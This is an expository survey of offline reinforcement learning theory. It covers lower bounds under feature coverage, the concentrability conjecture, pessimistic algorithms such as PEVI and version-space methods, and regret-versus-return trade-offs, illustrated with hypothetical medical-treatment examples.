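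Sutton and Barto had suggested in their textbook that one way to do this is to hide each state's identity and show the algorithm only the state's *value profile*, the list of values that the candidate functions assign to that state for each action. Many popular methods, including fitted Q-iteration, use no other information about the state. Sutton and Barto used this restriction to construct two small environments that the algorithm cannot tell apart, even though the same function has a different Bellman error in each. However, their candidate set did not contain the true value function.

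Chen and Jiang proved that small examples of this kind cannot show hardness once the set is realizable. If two states have the same profile, every candidate gives them the same values, including the true optimal value function, which is one of the candidates. The algorithm can therefore merge the two states, estimate the transitions between merged states and compute a good policy. If the data cover every state-action pair well enough, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of states. A hard example would need both a huge number of states and a small coefficient. The tree has a huge number of states, but its coefficient is not small.

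Chen and Jiang therefore only conjectured that concentrability and realizability alone are not enough. Formally, the conjecture is that there is a family of environments, with the same states, actions and discount, for which no algorithm that accesses states only through their value profiles can learn a near-optimal policy from a number of samples polynomial in C, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), log|ℱ|, 1/ε and 1/δ. Here ℱ contains exactly the family's optimal value functions, so it is realizable by construction. In ordinary regression, by contrast, well-spread data and a set containing the right function are enough. Chen and Jiang added that even a proof would not show that completeness is necessary, since some other extra assumption might suffice. The negative result came from Foster and colleagues, in a 2022 paper cited by Che, and a later section explains their construction.

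## 2020: exponential lower bounds when the data cover only the features

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, found problems of the kind that Chen and Jiang had looked for, but under a weaker coverage condition, in which the data cover the features but lack some states and actions. The instance worked through below has only 110 states and two actions, yet estimating a policy's value in it takes about ten billion records.

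### Assumptions that are enough for one decision

An episode has H decisions, and each decision has its own set of states, called a level. For every state and action, the learner knows a feature vector φ(s,a) of d numbers, with length at most 1. The first assumption is that the value of *every* policy is linear in these features. For each policy π and level h, there is a vector θ such that

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h^\pi\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

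Realizability would require this only for the policy under evaluation.

The second assumption is that the data cover the features as well as any dataset could. At each level, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_μ, the average of φφᵀ over the data, equals 1/d. It can't be larger, because the d eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the feature vectors, which is at most 1.

When H = 1, this is supervised learning, which means predicting outcomes from examples with known answers, and least-squares regression solves it. With n records and rewards between −1 and 1, the standard error of the predicted reward is at most about √(d/n) for any state and action, including pairs that never occur in the data. For d = 20 features and n = 8,000 records, this bound is about 0.05.

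Longer episodes are a different matter. Wang and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is an environment, satisfying both assumptions, in which the algorithm needs on the order of

$$(d/2)^H$$

records to estimate the value of any policy to within a constant error with probability at least 0.9.

### One missing state per level

In an example with d = 20 and H = 10, each level has ten ordinary states, numbered 1 to 10, and one missing state, which never appears in the data. There are two actions. From an ordinary state, "stay" leads to the state with the same number on the next level, and "switch" leads to the next level's missing state. From a missing state, both actions lead to the next level's missing state, so an episode that reaches one never returns to an ordinary state.

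The features work as follows. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Switching in ordinary state c has the feature vector e_c, and staying there has e_{10+c}. In the missing state, both actions have the feature vector

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\,(e_1+e_2+\dots+e_{10}).$$

At each level, the data contain the 20 combinations of ordinary state and action equally often. Each of the 20 coordinate vectors therefore makes up a twentieth of the data, and every eigenvalue is 1/20, as the second assumption requires.

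The missing state's vector is the average of the ten switching vectors, stretched to length 1. The stretching causes the trouble. Suppose there are ten symptoms, and every patient in the records has exactly one, at severity 1. The missing patient has all ten at severity 0.316. Both kinds of patient have feature vectors of length 1, but the missing patient's severities add up to 3.16. If each symptom alone changes the outcome by v, a linear model has to predict a change of √10·v, or about 3.16v, for the missing patient.

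This repeats at every level. Switching from an ordinary state earns no reward and leads to the next level's missing state, so it is worth as much as that missing state. Linearity then makes the missing state on the *same* level as the ordinary state worth √10 times as much. The values therefore grow by a factor of √10 per level from the last level back to the first.

At the last level, every ordinary state pays +1 with probability (1 + r₀)/2 and −1 otherwise, so the average reward is r₀. Consider two possible worlds, one with r₀ = 0 and one with r₀ = 10⁻⁵ = 0.00001. In the second world, the chance of a +1 is 0.500005. The missing states have fixed rewards, chosen to keep the values linear:

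| Level | Value of switching from an ordinary state | Value of the missing state | Reward in the missing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0000316 | 0.0000316 |
| 9 | 0.0000316 | 0.0001 | 0.0000684 |
| 5 | 0.00316 | 0.01 | 0.00684 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 1 | 0.684 |

At level 10 the episode ends after either action, so the first value there is the average reward. In the world with r₀ = 0, every entry in the table is zero. The values of staying depend on the policy, but linearity still holds because each of them has its own coordinate.

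Every episode starts in the missing state at level 1. Since the action makes no difference there or later, all policies have the same value, 1 in the biased world and 0 in the other. An estimate with an error below ½ is therefore enough to tell which world is real.

But the records of the first nine levels are the same in both worlds, with zero reward and the same transitions. The learner can use only the last level's rewards to tell the worlds apart, which means distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.500005. This takes on the order of 1/r₀² flips, or 10¹⁰. A simple threshold test that is right 90% of the time in either world needs about 66 billion. For general d and H, the bias r₀ is (d/2)^(−H/2), which gives the (d/2)^H in the theorem.

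Someone who could run the policy would need only one episode to tell the two worlds apart, because the first reward is 0 in one and 0.684 in the other. This gap between fixed data and interaction, which a later section covers further, is the main subject of *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020).

Finding a good policy is as hard as evaluating one. Wang and colleagues add a decision at the start of the example, where the first action ends the episode with a reward of 0.5 and the second enters the environment just described. Without billions of records, a learner can't reliably tell which action is better. At deployment, the wrong choice earns 0.5 less than the right one, whether the learner enters in the zero-reward world or declines in the biased world.

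The example still works if the coordinate vectors are only nearly perpendicular. The missing state can also combine them with unequal weights, as long as the sum of the weights is large enough.

### Data that a policy could have collected

The example looks artificial in one respect, because every episode starts in a state that the log never contains, so no policy could have produced the log. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second example whose data come from an actual behaviour policy. From the second level on, this policy often reaches the special state but never takes the target policy's action there. Hospital records could easily have a similar gap if doctors regularly saw a certain type of patient but never gave them a particular drug.

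In this version, the transitions are random and the only rewards come at the end, +1 for a good ending and −1 for a bad one. In the first world, the target policy reaches the two endings equally often. In the second, it always reaches the good one. The recorded data differ only at the second-to-last level, where the ordinary states lead to the good ending with probability ½ in the first world and slightly more in the second. With 22 features and 12 decisions, the second probability is again 0.500005.

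The proof gives a lower bound of order (d/2 − 1)^(H−2), although the theorem states the smaller exponent H/2. The result has to be weaker in two respects. It concerns one target policy, since averaging the behaviour policy's recorded returns is enough to evaluate that policy, and it assumes linearity only for the target policy. But it also shows that the problem isn't limited to rewards, because a small error in estimated transition probabilities can grow in the same way.

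### How least squares multiplies an error

The natural algorithm for this setting is least-squares policy evaluation, a version of fitted value iteration for one given policy that works backwards from the last level to the first. Wang and colleagues derived an exact expression for its error. Leaving out a small regularization term, the error in the fitted parameters satisfies

$$\hat\theta_h-\theta_h=\text{noise}_h+\hat\Sigma_h^{-1}\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s',\pi(s'))^\top\big]\,(\hat\theta_{h+1}-\theta_{h+1}),$$

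where the hats on the right mark averages over the records. Each level adds some noise of its own and multiplies the error from the level after it by a matrix. If these matrices stretch the error, it grows geometrically.

Suppose the log for the example has a million records per level. About half of the last level's records are of switching, and their average reward typically differs from the true average by about 0.0014. The regression extrapolates from this average to the missing state, where the error grows to 0.0045. One level earlier the error is 0.014, then 0.045, and at level 1 it is about 141. The true value is either 0 or 1. Like the importance-sampling estimates in the first section, the estimate is unbiased but useless to anyone who has only one dataset. The lower bound shows that any estimator needs exponentially many records here.

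For an upper bound, Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of feature average at each level. One is Σ_h, the average of φφᵀ in the data for level h. The other, Σ̄_h, is the same average over the states that the previous level's records lead to, with actions chosen by π. (For the first level, it uses the starting state.) Let C_h be the largest factor by which Σ̄_h exceeds Σ_h in any direction. Then, with N records per level and probability at least 1 − δ,

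$$(\text{error})^2\;\lesssim\;\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H}C_h\Big)\,dH^5\sqrt{\frac{d\log(dH/\delta)}{N}}.$$

In the example, half of the records lead to the next missing state, whose feature direction has only 1/20 of the weight in the data. For the policy that always stays, C_h is therefore 10 at every level after the first. It is 20 at the first level, so the product over all levels is 20 billion. The formula gives a pessimistic sample size because it makes N grow with the square of this product, but it shows where the exponential growth comes from. Perfect feature coverage guarantees that each C_h is at most d, which is enough for one decision but allows the product to grow as large as d^H over H decisions.

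One escape is for the product to be small. As with trajectory weights, only policies close to current practice are likely to qualify.

Assuming completeness would also avoid the lower bound, because the example violates it. In the zero-reward world, suppose a candidate function gives the missing state at some level the value x. One level earlier, looking ahead with this candidate gives the value x both to switching from any ordinary state and to the missing state. But any linear function that gives x to the ten switching actions must give √10·x to the missing state, so the look-ahead is linear only if x = 0, the true value. The two-state example from 1996 violates completeness in the same way, with a factor of 2 in place of √10.

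Under completeness, regression can reproduce every look-ahead apart from sampling noise. A look-ahead averages over next states, and the error in an average can't exceed the largest error in the values being averaged. Errors from different levels therefore add instead of multiplying. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) explains the role of completeness in the same way. A polynomial number of records is enough when both completeness and feature coverage hold.

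Wang and colleagues concluded that efficient offline learning is impossible without either a small distribution shift or a representation condition much stronger than realizability. This goes somewhat further than their theorem, which shows that their two assumptions are insufficient but not that these two conditions are the only useful additions, and later work found others. The section on checking a policy before deployment covers experiments on how often errors grow like this in practice.

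### When no amount of data is enough

Ten billion records are enough to solve the example above. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) adapts the idea to discounted rewards and gives a much simpler example that no algorithm can solve, even with infinite data.

State A leads to state B with no reward. State B leads to itself and gives an unknown reward r at every step. Each state has a single action, and the only feature equals γ in A and 1 in B. All the data come from A. The value of B is r/(1 − γ) and the value of A is γr/(1 − γ), so the value function is linear in the feature for any r.

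Every record is the same: start in A, receive nothing, arrive in B. If γ = 0.99 and r can be anything between 0 and 1, the value of A can be anything between 0 and 99, and the log contains no information about it. Linearity doesn't help either. With θ as the unknown coefficient, the only equation that the records supply is

$$\gamma\theta=0+\gamma\cdot\theta,$$

which is true for every θ. Yet feature coverage looks excellent. The average squared feature is γ² = 0.98, and the largest possible value is 1.

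Adding one more state gives a decision problem with the same flaw. Suppose a second action in A leads to a state C that gives an unknown reward r′ forever, and there are two features, one for each branch. Then r and r′ can independently take any values, so even infinitely many records from A give a learner no basis for choosing between the two actions.

This trick doesn't carry over directly to problems with a fixed number of decisions, where the coverage condition applies to each level separately. B would be on the second level, and the data for that level would have to include a record with a nonzero feature. In the discounted problem, the same coefficient applies to all states, so records from A also count as coverage of B's feature. Researchers usually expect results for the two settings to match, with 1/(1 − γ) replacing H. Amortila and colleagues left open whether this mismatch reflects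 a fundamental difference.

Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, connected the two results. They rebuilt the chain of missing states for the discounted setting. Since one parameter vector now has to serve every level, the levels can't reuse the same features, so the construction divides the d features into groups of m and gives each level its own group. Each step back along the chain multiplies the value by √m·γ, where √m comes from the missing state's feature vector and γ from discounting. The value grows only if mγ² is greater than 1. A group can't contain more than d features, so the construction requires

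$$d\gamma^2>1.$$

The number of records then grows roughly like (mγ²)^(d/m), which is exponential in the number of features. With γ = 0.99 and 80 features in groups of four, there are 20 levels and this expression is about 700 billion.

Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett also vary the quality of the coverage by mixing in records from extra states that, like A, have features shortened by γ and lead to the ordinary states without reward. The smallest eigenvalue is then q/d, for any q from γ² to 1. At q = 1, the best possible coverage, the number of samples needed is exponential. At q = γ², all the data come from the extra states and no finite number of samples is enough, as in the two-state example.

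They also proved that least-squares policy evaluation works with a polynomial number of records under two conditions. The data must cover the starting state's features, and in every direction, the features of the next states must have less than 1/γ² times the weight of the features in the data. The two-state example just misses the second condition, because the squared feature of the next state is 1 and the average squared feature in the data is γ², a ratio of exactly 1/γ².

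Feature coverage misses these failures because it looks only at the recorded states and actions, and not at what follows them. Least-squares temporal-difference learning, a classical method for this problem, solves a linear equation Mθ = b with

$$M=\mathbb E_\mu\big[\phi(s,a)\,(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\,\phi(s',a'))^\top\big].$$

In the two-state example, M = γ(γ − γ) = 0, so the equation has no unique solution. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) works out exactly when classical linear methods can identify a value function. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, build a coverage coefficient from the same matrix:

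$$C_\phi^\pi=(1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top M^{-1}\,\Sigma_\mu\,M^{-\top}\phi_0,$$

where φ₀ is the policy's average feature vector at the start. For large datasets, the squared error of the method is at most proportional to this coefficient divided by the number of records. If completeness also holds, the coefficient reduces to the one from the previous section that compares the policy's mean feature vector with the data.

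### Why the 2019 conjecture stayed open

The conjecture concerned concentrability, not feature coverage. In Wang and colleagues' construction, every policy starts in a state missing from the data, so C_π is infinite. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2022), Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this "under-coverage" and take it as a sign that feature coverage may be the wrong assumption for offline learning. They also note that with finitely many states and actions, concentrability guarantees that enough data will identify a good policy, which rules out anything like the two-state example.

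The objection is correct about the conjecture, but an infinite C_π can't fully explain the hardness. With a single decision, the missing state also makes C_π infinite, yet 8,000 records are still plenty because the true reward is linear and regression can estimate it at the missing state.

The coefficient C^sq from the previous section, which compares Bellman errors instead of probabilities, is more informative. Suppose the real world has zero rewards and the candidate is the value function from the biased world. On the data, its Bellman error is zero at the first nine levels and 0.00001 at the last. In the missing state at level 1, the error is 0.684. Squaring these errors and averaging over the levels gives a ratio of about 5 billion, so C^sq is at least that large. In the two-state example, C^sq is infinite because every candidate has zero error on the data and only the correct one has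 zero error in B. In both examples, C^sq roughly reflects how much data is needed.

A standard check in regression is whether the data contain every feature direction with reasonable weight. The logs in these examples pass this check perfectly or almost perfectly, but a policy's value can still be impossible to estimate from them. That is a practical warning for anyone with a real dataset, and it applies whether or not the conjecture is true.

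Settling the conjecture required a much larger environment, because Chen and Jiang's result about small environments also applies here. If the log included the missing states, a single record of the missing state at level 1 would be enough to tell which world is the real one.

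## 2021: pessimism and coverage of a single policy

The 2019 conjecture concerned whether a correct value function is enough when the data cover every policy. While it remained open, several groups kept strong assumptions about the candidate functions and studied how little coverage an algorithm needs. Under those assumptions, coverage of one good policy is enough if the algorithm estimates values conservatively where data are scarce, an approach theorists call *pessimism*.

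### Ninety perfect records

A *bandit*, a decision problem with one state and one step, already shows the idea. Suppose a log contains 1,001 treatments, each of which either works or fails. Treatment A works 80% of the time and has 10,000 records. Each of the others works 30% of the time and has two records. The chance that both patients on one of these treatments recovered is 0.3² = 0.09, so about 90 treatments have an estimated success rate of 100%. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate will pick one of these, and future patients will recover 30% of the time instead of 80%. More records of A wouldn't help, because its estimate would still be about 80%.

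Each of the 1,001 estimates is unbiased, but the treatment with the highest estimate is likely to have a large error in its favour, because the choice uses the same data that produced the errors. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this "spurious correlation" and distinguish it from uncertainty about the best action, which no algorithm can avoid.

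Confidence intervals solve the problem. By a standard inequality, with 95% probability all 1,001 true rates lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\cdot 1001/0.05)}{2N}}\approx\frac{2.3}{\sqrt N}$$

of their estimates, where N is the number of records of the treatment. For A this is 0.023, so its interval runs from roughly 0.78 to 0.82. For a treatment with two records it is 1.6, so a perfect record is compatible with any success rate at all, and the lower end of the interval is 0. The pessimistic rule picks the treatment with the highest lower end, which is A.

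The proof that this works in general takes two lines. Let R(a) be the true mean of action a and R⁻(a) the lower end of its interval. Let a\* be the best action and â the one the rule picks. If all the intervals are correct, then

$$\begin{aligned}R(a^*)-R(\hat a)&\le R(a^*)-R^-(\hat a)\\&\le R(a^*)-R^-(a^*).\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because R⁻(â) is at most R(â), and the second because â maximizes R⁻. The remaining term is the amount by which the rule may underrate the *best* action, which is at most 0.046 here. The widths of the other 1,000 intervals don't affect the bound, and their number affects it only through the logarithm. A makes up 10,000 of the 12,000 records, so the concentrability coefficient of "always A" is 1.2. The coefficient for each of the other treatments is 6,000, but the bound no longer depends on it.

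Jiang and Xie point out that the proof works for any action a\*, not just the best one. So if the best action has a wide interval, the rule still does almost as well as a slightly worse action with a narrow interval.

### Value iteration with a penalty

As an earlier section showed, a greedy policy's loss has one term for underestimating the best policy's value and another for overestimating the chosen policy's value. Only the second term requires all-policy coverage. If the fitted function never overestimates any value, that term can't be positive, so all-policy coverage becomes unnecessary.

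Jin and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI, for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the last step. At each step h, it estimates the look-ahead from the data by regression, subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s,a), clips the result to the possible range, and chooses the action with the highest value in each state. Methods that explore often add a term of the same form instead of subtracting it, to direct the learner toward states and actions with little data.

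The penalty has to be large enough. With high probability, at every step and for every state and action, the estimated look-ahead must be within Γ_h(s,a) of the exact one. The fitted value f_h is then at most the exact look-ahead, and falls short of it by at most 2Γ_h. The second term of the loss is therefore zero or negative and the first gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

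The penalty is averaged over the states and actions that the *best* policy visits. In a small environment with a separate estimate for each state-action pair, a pair's penalty shrinks like one over the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the log. If the environment is also deterministic, the loss depends only on how often the log contains each step of the single best path.

Penalties at later steps also lower the estimated values of earlier actions. Suppose the data cover thousands of patients who took drug B today but contain almost nothing about their options tomorrow. The immediate effect of B is well known, but PEVI includes tomorrow's penalized values when it estimates B's total value, so it avoids B unless the immediate benefit is large.

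This theorem makes no assumption about coverage. If the data do not cover the best policy, the penalties along its path are large and the bound is weak, but it still holds. The theorem does assume that rewards and next states follow the environment's probabilities given the recorded state and action, although the person collecting the data may choose actions in any way, even adaptively. A medical log would violate this assumption if doctors reacted to a patient's pallor but did not record it.

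The harder requirement is a penalty that is valid at *every* state and action. Jin and colleagues construct one for low-rank environments with d known features in which the rewards are linear too. It is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the records for step h plus the identity matrix, and β is of order dH, up to logarithms. The penalty is large in feature directions that the log rarely contains. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the resulting bound by more than a factor of about β in the worst case.

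PEVI needs more than Bellman completeness, because subtracting a penalty from a candidate usually gives a function outside the candidate set. The look-ahead of *any* function has to lie in the set, and for linear candidates, Jiang and Xie note that this holds only in the low-rank environments just described. In return, PEVI needs only one linear regression per step. With neural networks, the regression is still easy but the penalty isn't, since nobody has a generally valid confidence interval for a network's prediction at every input. A common substitute computes the linear penalty from the network's last layer, but this loses the guarantee.

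### How many records a table needs

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies environments small enough for the algorithm to keep a table of all states and actions. It measures how well the data cover the best policy by that policy's concentrability coefficient, C\*. If C\* = 1, the log comes from an expert who acts optimally, and the task is imitation. Larger values mean that more of the log shows other behavior.

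In a bandit with N records, picking the action with the highest lower confidence bound loses at most about √(C\*/N), up to logarithmic factors. For C\* of 2 or more, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. For C\* below 2, the best action makes up more than half the records, so the chance of error from copying the most common action falls exponentially with N. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases.

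Copying stops working as soon as there are two kinds of patients. Suppose half of all future patients are of type 1 and half of type 2. In the log, slightly under a third of the records show type 1 patients receiving the right treatment, slightly over a third show them receiving the wrong one, and the rest show type 2 patients receiving the right one. C\* is only a little over 1.5, but someone who copies the most common choice gives every type 1 patient the wrong treatment, however long the log is. The pessimistic rule looks at outcomes as well as frequencies and gets this right. With S types of patient its expected loss is at most about

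$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. The second part comes from types whose best treatment never appears in the log.

For decisions over many steps, the 2021 analysis has an upper bound that is larger than its lower bound:

$$\text{upper: }\sqrt{\frac{SC^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}},\qquad \text{lower: }\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}+\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}.$$

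Rashidinejad and colleagues expected that basing the penalty on the observed variance of the outcomes, instead of their largest possible range, would close the gap in the horizon. Li and colleagues confirmed this in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reducing the fifth power of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), to the third. With 100 states, γ = 0.99 and C\* = 2, coming within 10 points of the best policy on a scale of 0 to 100 takes about 20 billion records by the 2021 formula and 2 million by the 2022 formula, ignoring constants and logarithms. Computation is not an obstacle in either case. The 2021 algorithm makes log N/(1 − γ) passes over the table for N records, which is about 1,400 passes for a million records.

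### Keeping every function that fits the data

A penalty at every state can be more cautious than necessary. In the dosing example from an earlier section, the new policy's coverage coefficient is 1 if errors in the slope can cancel. PEVI penalizes each dose separately, and its version of the coefficient is 13.5.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism only once, to the value at the start. For each policy π in a given class Π, their method keeps every candidate function whose Bellman error on the data, estimated as in the method of Antos and colleagues, is small. The surviving functions form the *version space*, ℱ_π. Each predicts a value for π, the lowest prediction is the policy's score, and the method returns the policy with the highest score:

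$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}J_f(\pi).$$

The proof combines two arguments that have already appeared. With high probability, the true value function of every policy survives, so each score is a lower bound on the policy's value. By the two-line argument, the loss compared with any policy π is then at most the gap between π's value and its score. The function that produced this score has a small Bellman error on the data, and the four-step derivation from the section on concentrability turns that into

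$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a greedy learner, the same formula has the *largest* coefficient over all policies in place of C_π. The refined coefficients C^sq and C^avg can also replace C_π here.

Xie and colleagues assume realizability and completeness for every policy in the class. Jiang and Xie later showed that completeness is needed only for the policy one wants to compete with. For each other policy, it is enough that the candidates include its true value function, because this makes the policy's score a valid lower bound. A later section covers the case where the candidates include only the best policy's value function.

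The theorem also applies to policies that occasionally leave the data. If a policy makes 1% of its decisions in places absent from the log, C_π is infinite. But the proof can split the policy's occupancy into a covered part and the remaining 1%, and bound the two separately. With γ = 0.9, the uncovered part adds at most about a fifth of the largest possible value V, and less if the surviving functions agree there. The algorithm doesn't use the split, so it doesn't have to be specified in advance.

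The method as stated is impractical for large policy classes because it scores every policy in the class, and with two actions and 100 states there are already 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Xie and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, pessimistic soft policy iteration. It starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In each round it finds a function that predicts a low value for the current policy and has a small Bellman error, then makes the actions to which this function assigns high values somewhat more likely. The final policy draws one of the policies from all the rounds at random for each episode.

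The second method is computationally efficient for linear functions. For other classes, it requires a solver for a difficult minimax problem. Practical versions with neural networks replace that step with ordinary value updates, so the proof no longer applies to them. The second method's guarantee is also weaker than the first's. The first method's error falls like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. The second method's error falls like n^(−1/5) in general, so halving it takes 32 times as much data, and like n^(−1/3) in the linear case, where halving it takes eight times as much.

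### What the guarantee promises

All these theorems guarantee that the learned policy does nearly as well as the best policy *that the data cover*. If one of the 1,000 rare treatments in the first example cured everybody, the pessimistic rule would still choose A, and a fifth of future patients would remain uncured even though the cure appears in the log twice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as avoiding poorly covered regions "even if the true value in those regions might be high". If every treatment in the log is bad, choosing the least bad one satisfies the guarantee.

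Pessimism doesn't contradict the exponential lower bounds of 2020 either. In one of those examples, the learner can take a certain reward of 0.5 or enter an environment worth either 0 or 1, and finding out which takes billions of records. With fewer records, the learner can't rule out 0, so a pessimistic learner takes the 0.5. If the environment was worth 1, the learner loses half the achievable reward. The data didn't cover that option, so the loss doesn't violate the guarantee. In the terms of the first section, pessimism reduces deployment harm but allows forgone benefit.

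### Return, regret and improvement on current practice

A pessimistic algorithm can maximize a policy's worst-case return or minimize its worst-case *regret*, the shortfall from the best policy's return. In most of reinforcement learning, maximizing return and minimizing regret are equivalent because the two add up to a constant. Jiang and Xie explain that this is no longer true under pessimism. The best achievable return differs between possible environments, so the environment where a policy has the lowest return may not be the one where it has the largest regret.

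Suppose a hospital has borrowed another hospital's records, which contain little about its own current treatment. Two worlds remain consistent with them, with these recovery rates:

| Treatment | World 1 | World 2 | Worst rate | Worst regret | Worst change from current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40 | 0 |
| Older drug | 40% | 40% | **40%** | 60 | −20 |
| Current plus supplement | 35% | 65% | 35% | 35 | **+5** |
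| New drug | 25% | 100% | 25% | **15** | −5 |

Each criterion selects a different treatment. Worst-case return favours the older drug, although it would mean 20 fewer recoveries per 100 patients if world 2 is real. Worst-case regret favours the new drug because its possible advantage is large. Giving the new drug to a random 80% of patients and the older one to the rest lowers the worst-case regret from 15 to 12. Only the last criterion measures whether patients would be worse off than they are now, and it selects the supplement.

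Maximizing the worst-case improvement over a reference policy yields a policy at least as good as the reference if the set of worlds considered contains the real one, the policy class contains the reference, and the optimizer finds the maximum. The reference improves on itself by exactly zero in every world, so the policy with the best worst case must improve on it by at least zero in every world. Jiang and Xie report that Bhardwaj and colleagues used this argument in 2023. The argument requires no coverage. Coverage of the reference matters for the result's other guarantee, that the learned policy also competes with any other policy the data cover.

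If the reference is the behaviour policy and the log is a fair sample of what it does, its coefficient is 1. Maximizing worst-case return then also protects current practice, but less strictly. Xie and colleagues show that the learned policy can fall below the behaviour policy only by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. Maximizing worst-case return is equivalent to maximizing worst-case improvement over current practice when current practice has the same value in every remaining world, since subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

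"No harm" here refers to an average over patients like those in the log, so a policy can be better on average and still be worse for a minority. The guarantee also doesn't protect against changes in the environment after the data were recorded. And current practice may already be harming patients, in which case a policy that does the same harm would still meet the guarantee.

Practical algorithms often try to stay close to the behaviour policy more directly, by penalizing actions it would rarely choose. Jiang and Xie object that even if the ratio of the learned policy's action probabilities to the behaviour policy's is bounded at each step, the product of these ratios can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The section on language models discusses this problem further.

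### Opponents and endless tasks

Covering one good policy isn't always enough. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that data covering an equilibrium may not be enough to find one.

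A one-step game shows why. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 2 then pays player 1 some amount. Half the log consists of (top, left) and half of (bottom, right), and the payment was always zero. In one world, (top, right) pays player 1 one unit and (bottom, left) costs player 1 one unit, so the equilibrium is (top, left). In the other world, these two payments are swapped and the equilibrium is (bottom, right). The equilibrium makes up half the log in either world, which gives a coefficient of 2, but the log is the same in both and so can't be used to tell them apart. If player 1 chooses top with probability p, player 2 can win 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. At least one of these is ½ or more, while an equilibrium strategy would lose nothing.

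To know that a strategy is safe, a player has to know what happens when the opponent deviates from the equilibrium. Cui and Du's condition, *unilateral concentration*, therefore requires the data to cover every combination of moves in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. They prove that this condition is necessary and that a pessimistic algorithm succeeds under it. In a one-step game where each player has 100 moves and the equilibrium uses one move per player, the data must cover 199 of the 10,000 combinations, including many moves that no good player would make.

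The other exception concerns tasks without an end, where the goal is the highest average reward per step in the long run. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) shows that data on only the states that the best policy keeps visiting are not enough. In the simplest case, a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a room where it earns a reward at every step, and the other to an empty room with no exit. In the long run, the best policy spends all its time in the first room, so data from that room count as perfect coverage, but they contain no information about which door to take.

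With discounting this gap can't occur, because the occupancy starts at the first step and gives the choice of door a weight of 1 − γ. That weight goes to zero as γ approaches 1, and a long-run average gives the choice no weight. Zurek and colleagues study less extreme environments, where every state that matters in the long run can be reached from every other. They prove that the problem persists there for any guarantee that depends only on the target policy, even with unlimited data from the states that policy keeps visiting.

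For each state that the best policy only passes through, a fixed number of records of the policy's action there is enough, whatever accuracy is required. This number is of order T², up to logarithmic factors, where T is the average time the policy takes to reach some central state from the worst starting point. If T is 20 steps, this is roughly 400 records per state. Only recurring states need more data as the accuracy requirement tightens.

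### Averaging over worlds instead of assuming the worst

A pessimistic learner treats every environment that fits the data as possible, however implausible. A Bayesian learner instead assigns probabilities to these environments and maximizes the average return across them. Its policy can also depend on what has happened since deployment, so it can learn which environment it is in and adapt.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a bandit with two actions and 100 steps. All the data comes from the first action, which succeeds half the time. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses that action. The Bayesian learner tries the second action for a while and then settles on the better one. It does slightly worse than the cautious learner if the second action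 is bad and much better if it is good. For example, a learner that tries the second action ten times before deciding gets about 40 more successes than the cautious learner over the 100 steps if that action succeeds 90% of the time, and about 4 fewer if it succeeds 10% of the time.

Those ten trials are exploration, so using an offline dataset has postponed the risk until deployment. Whether losing 4 successes is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is, which could range from a missed click to a patient's death.

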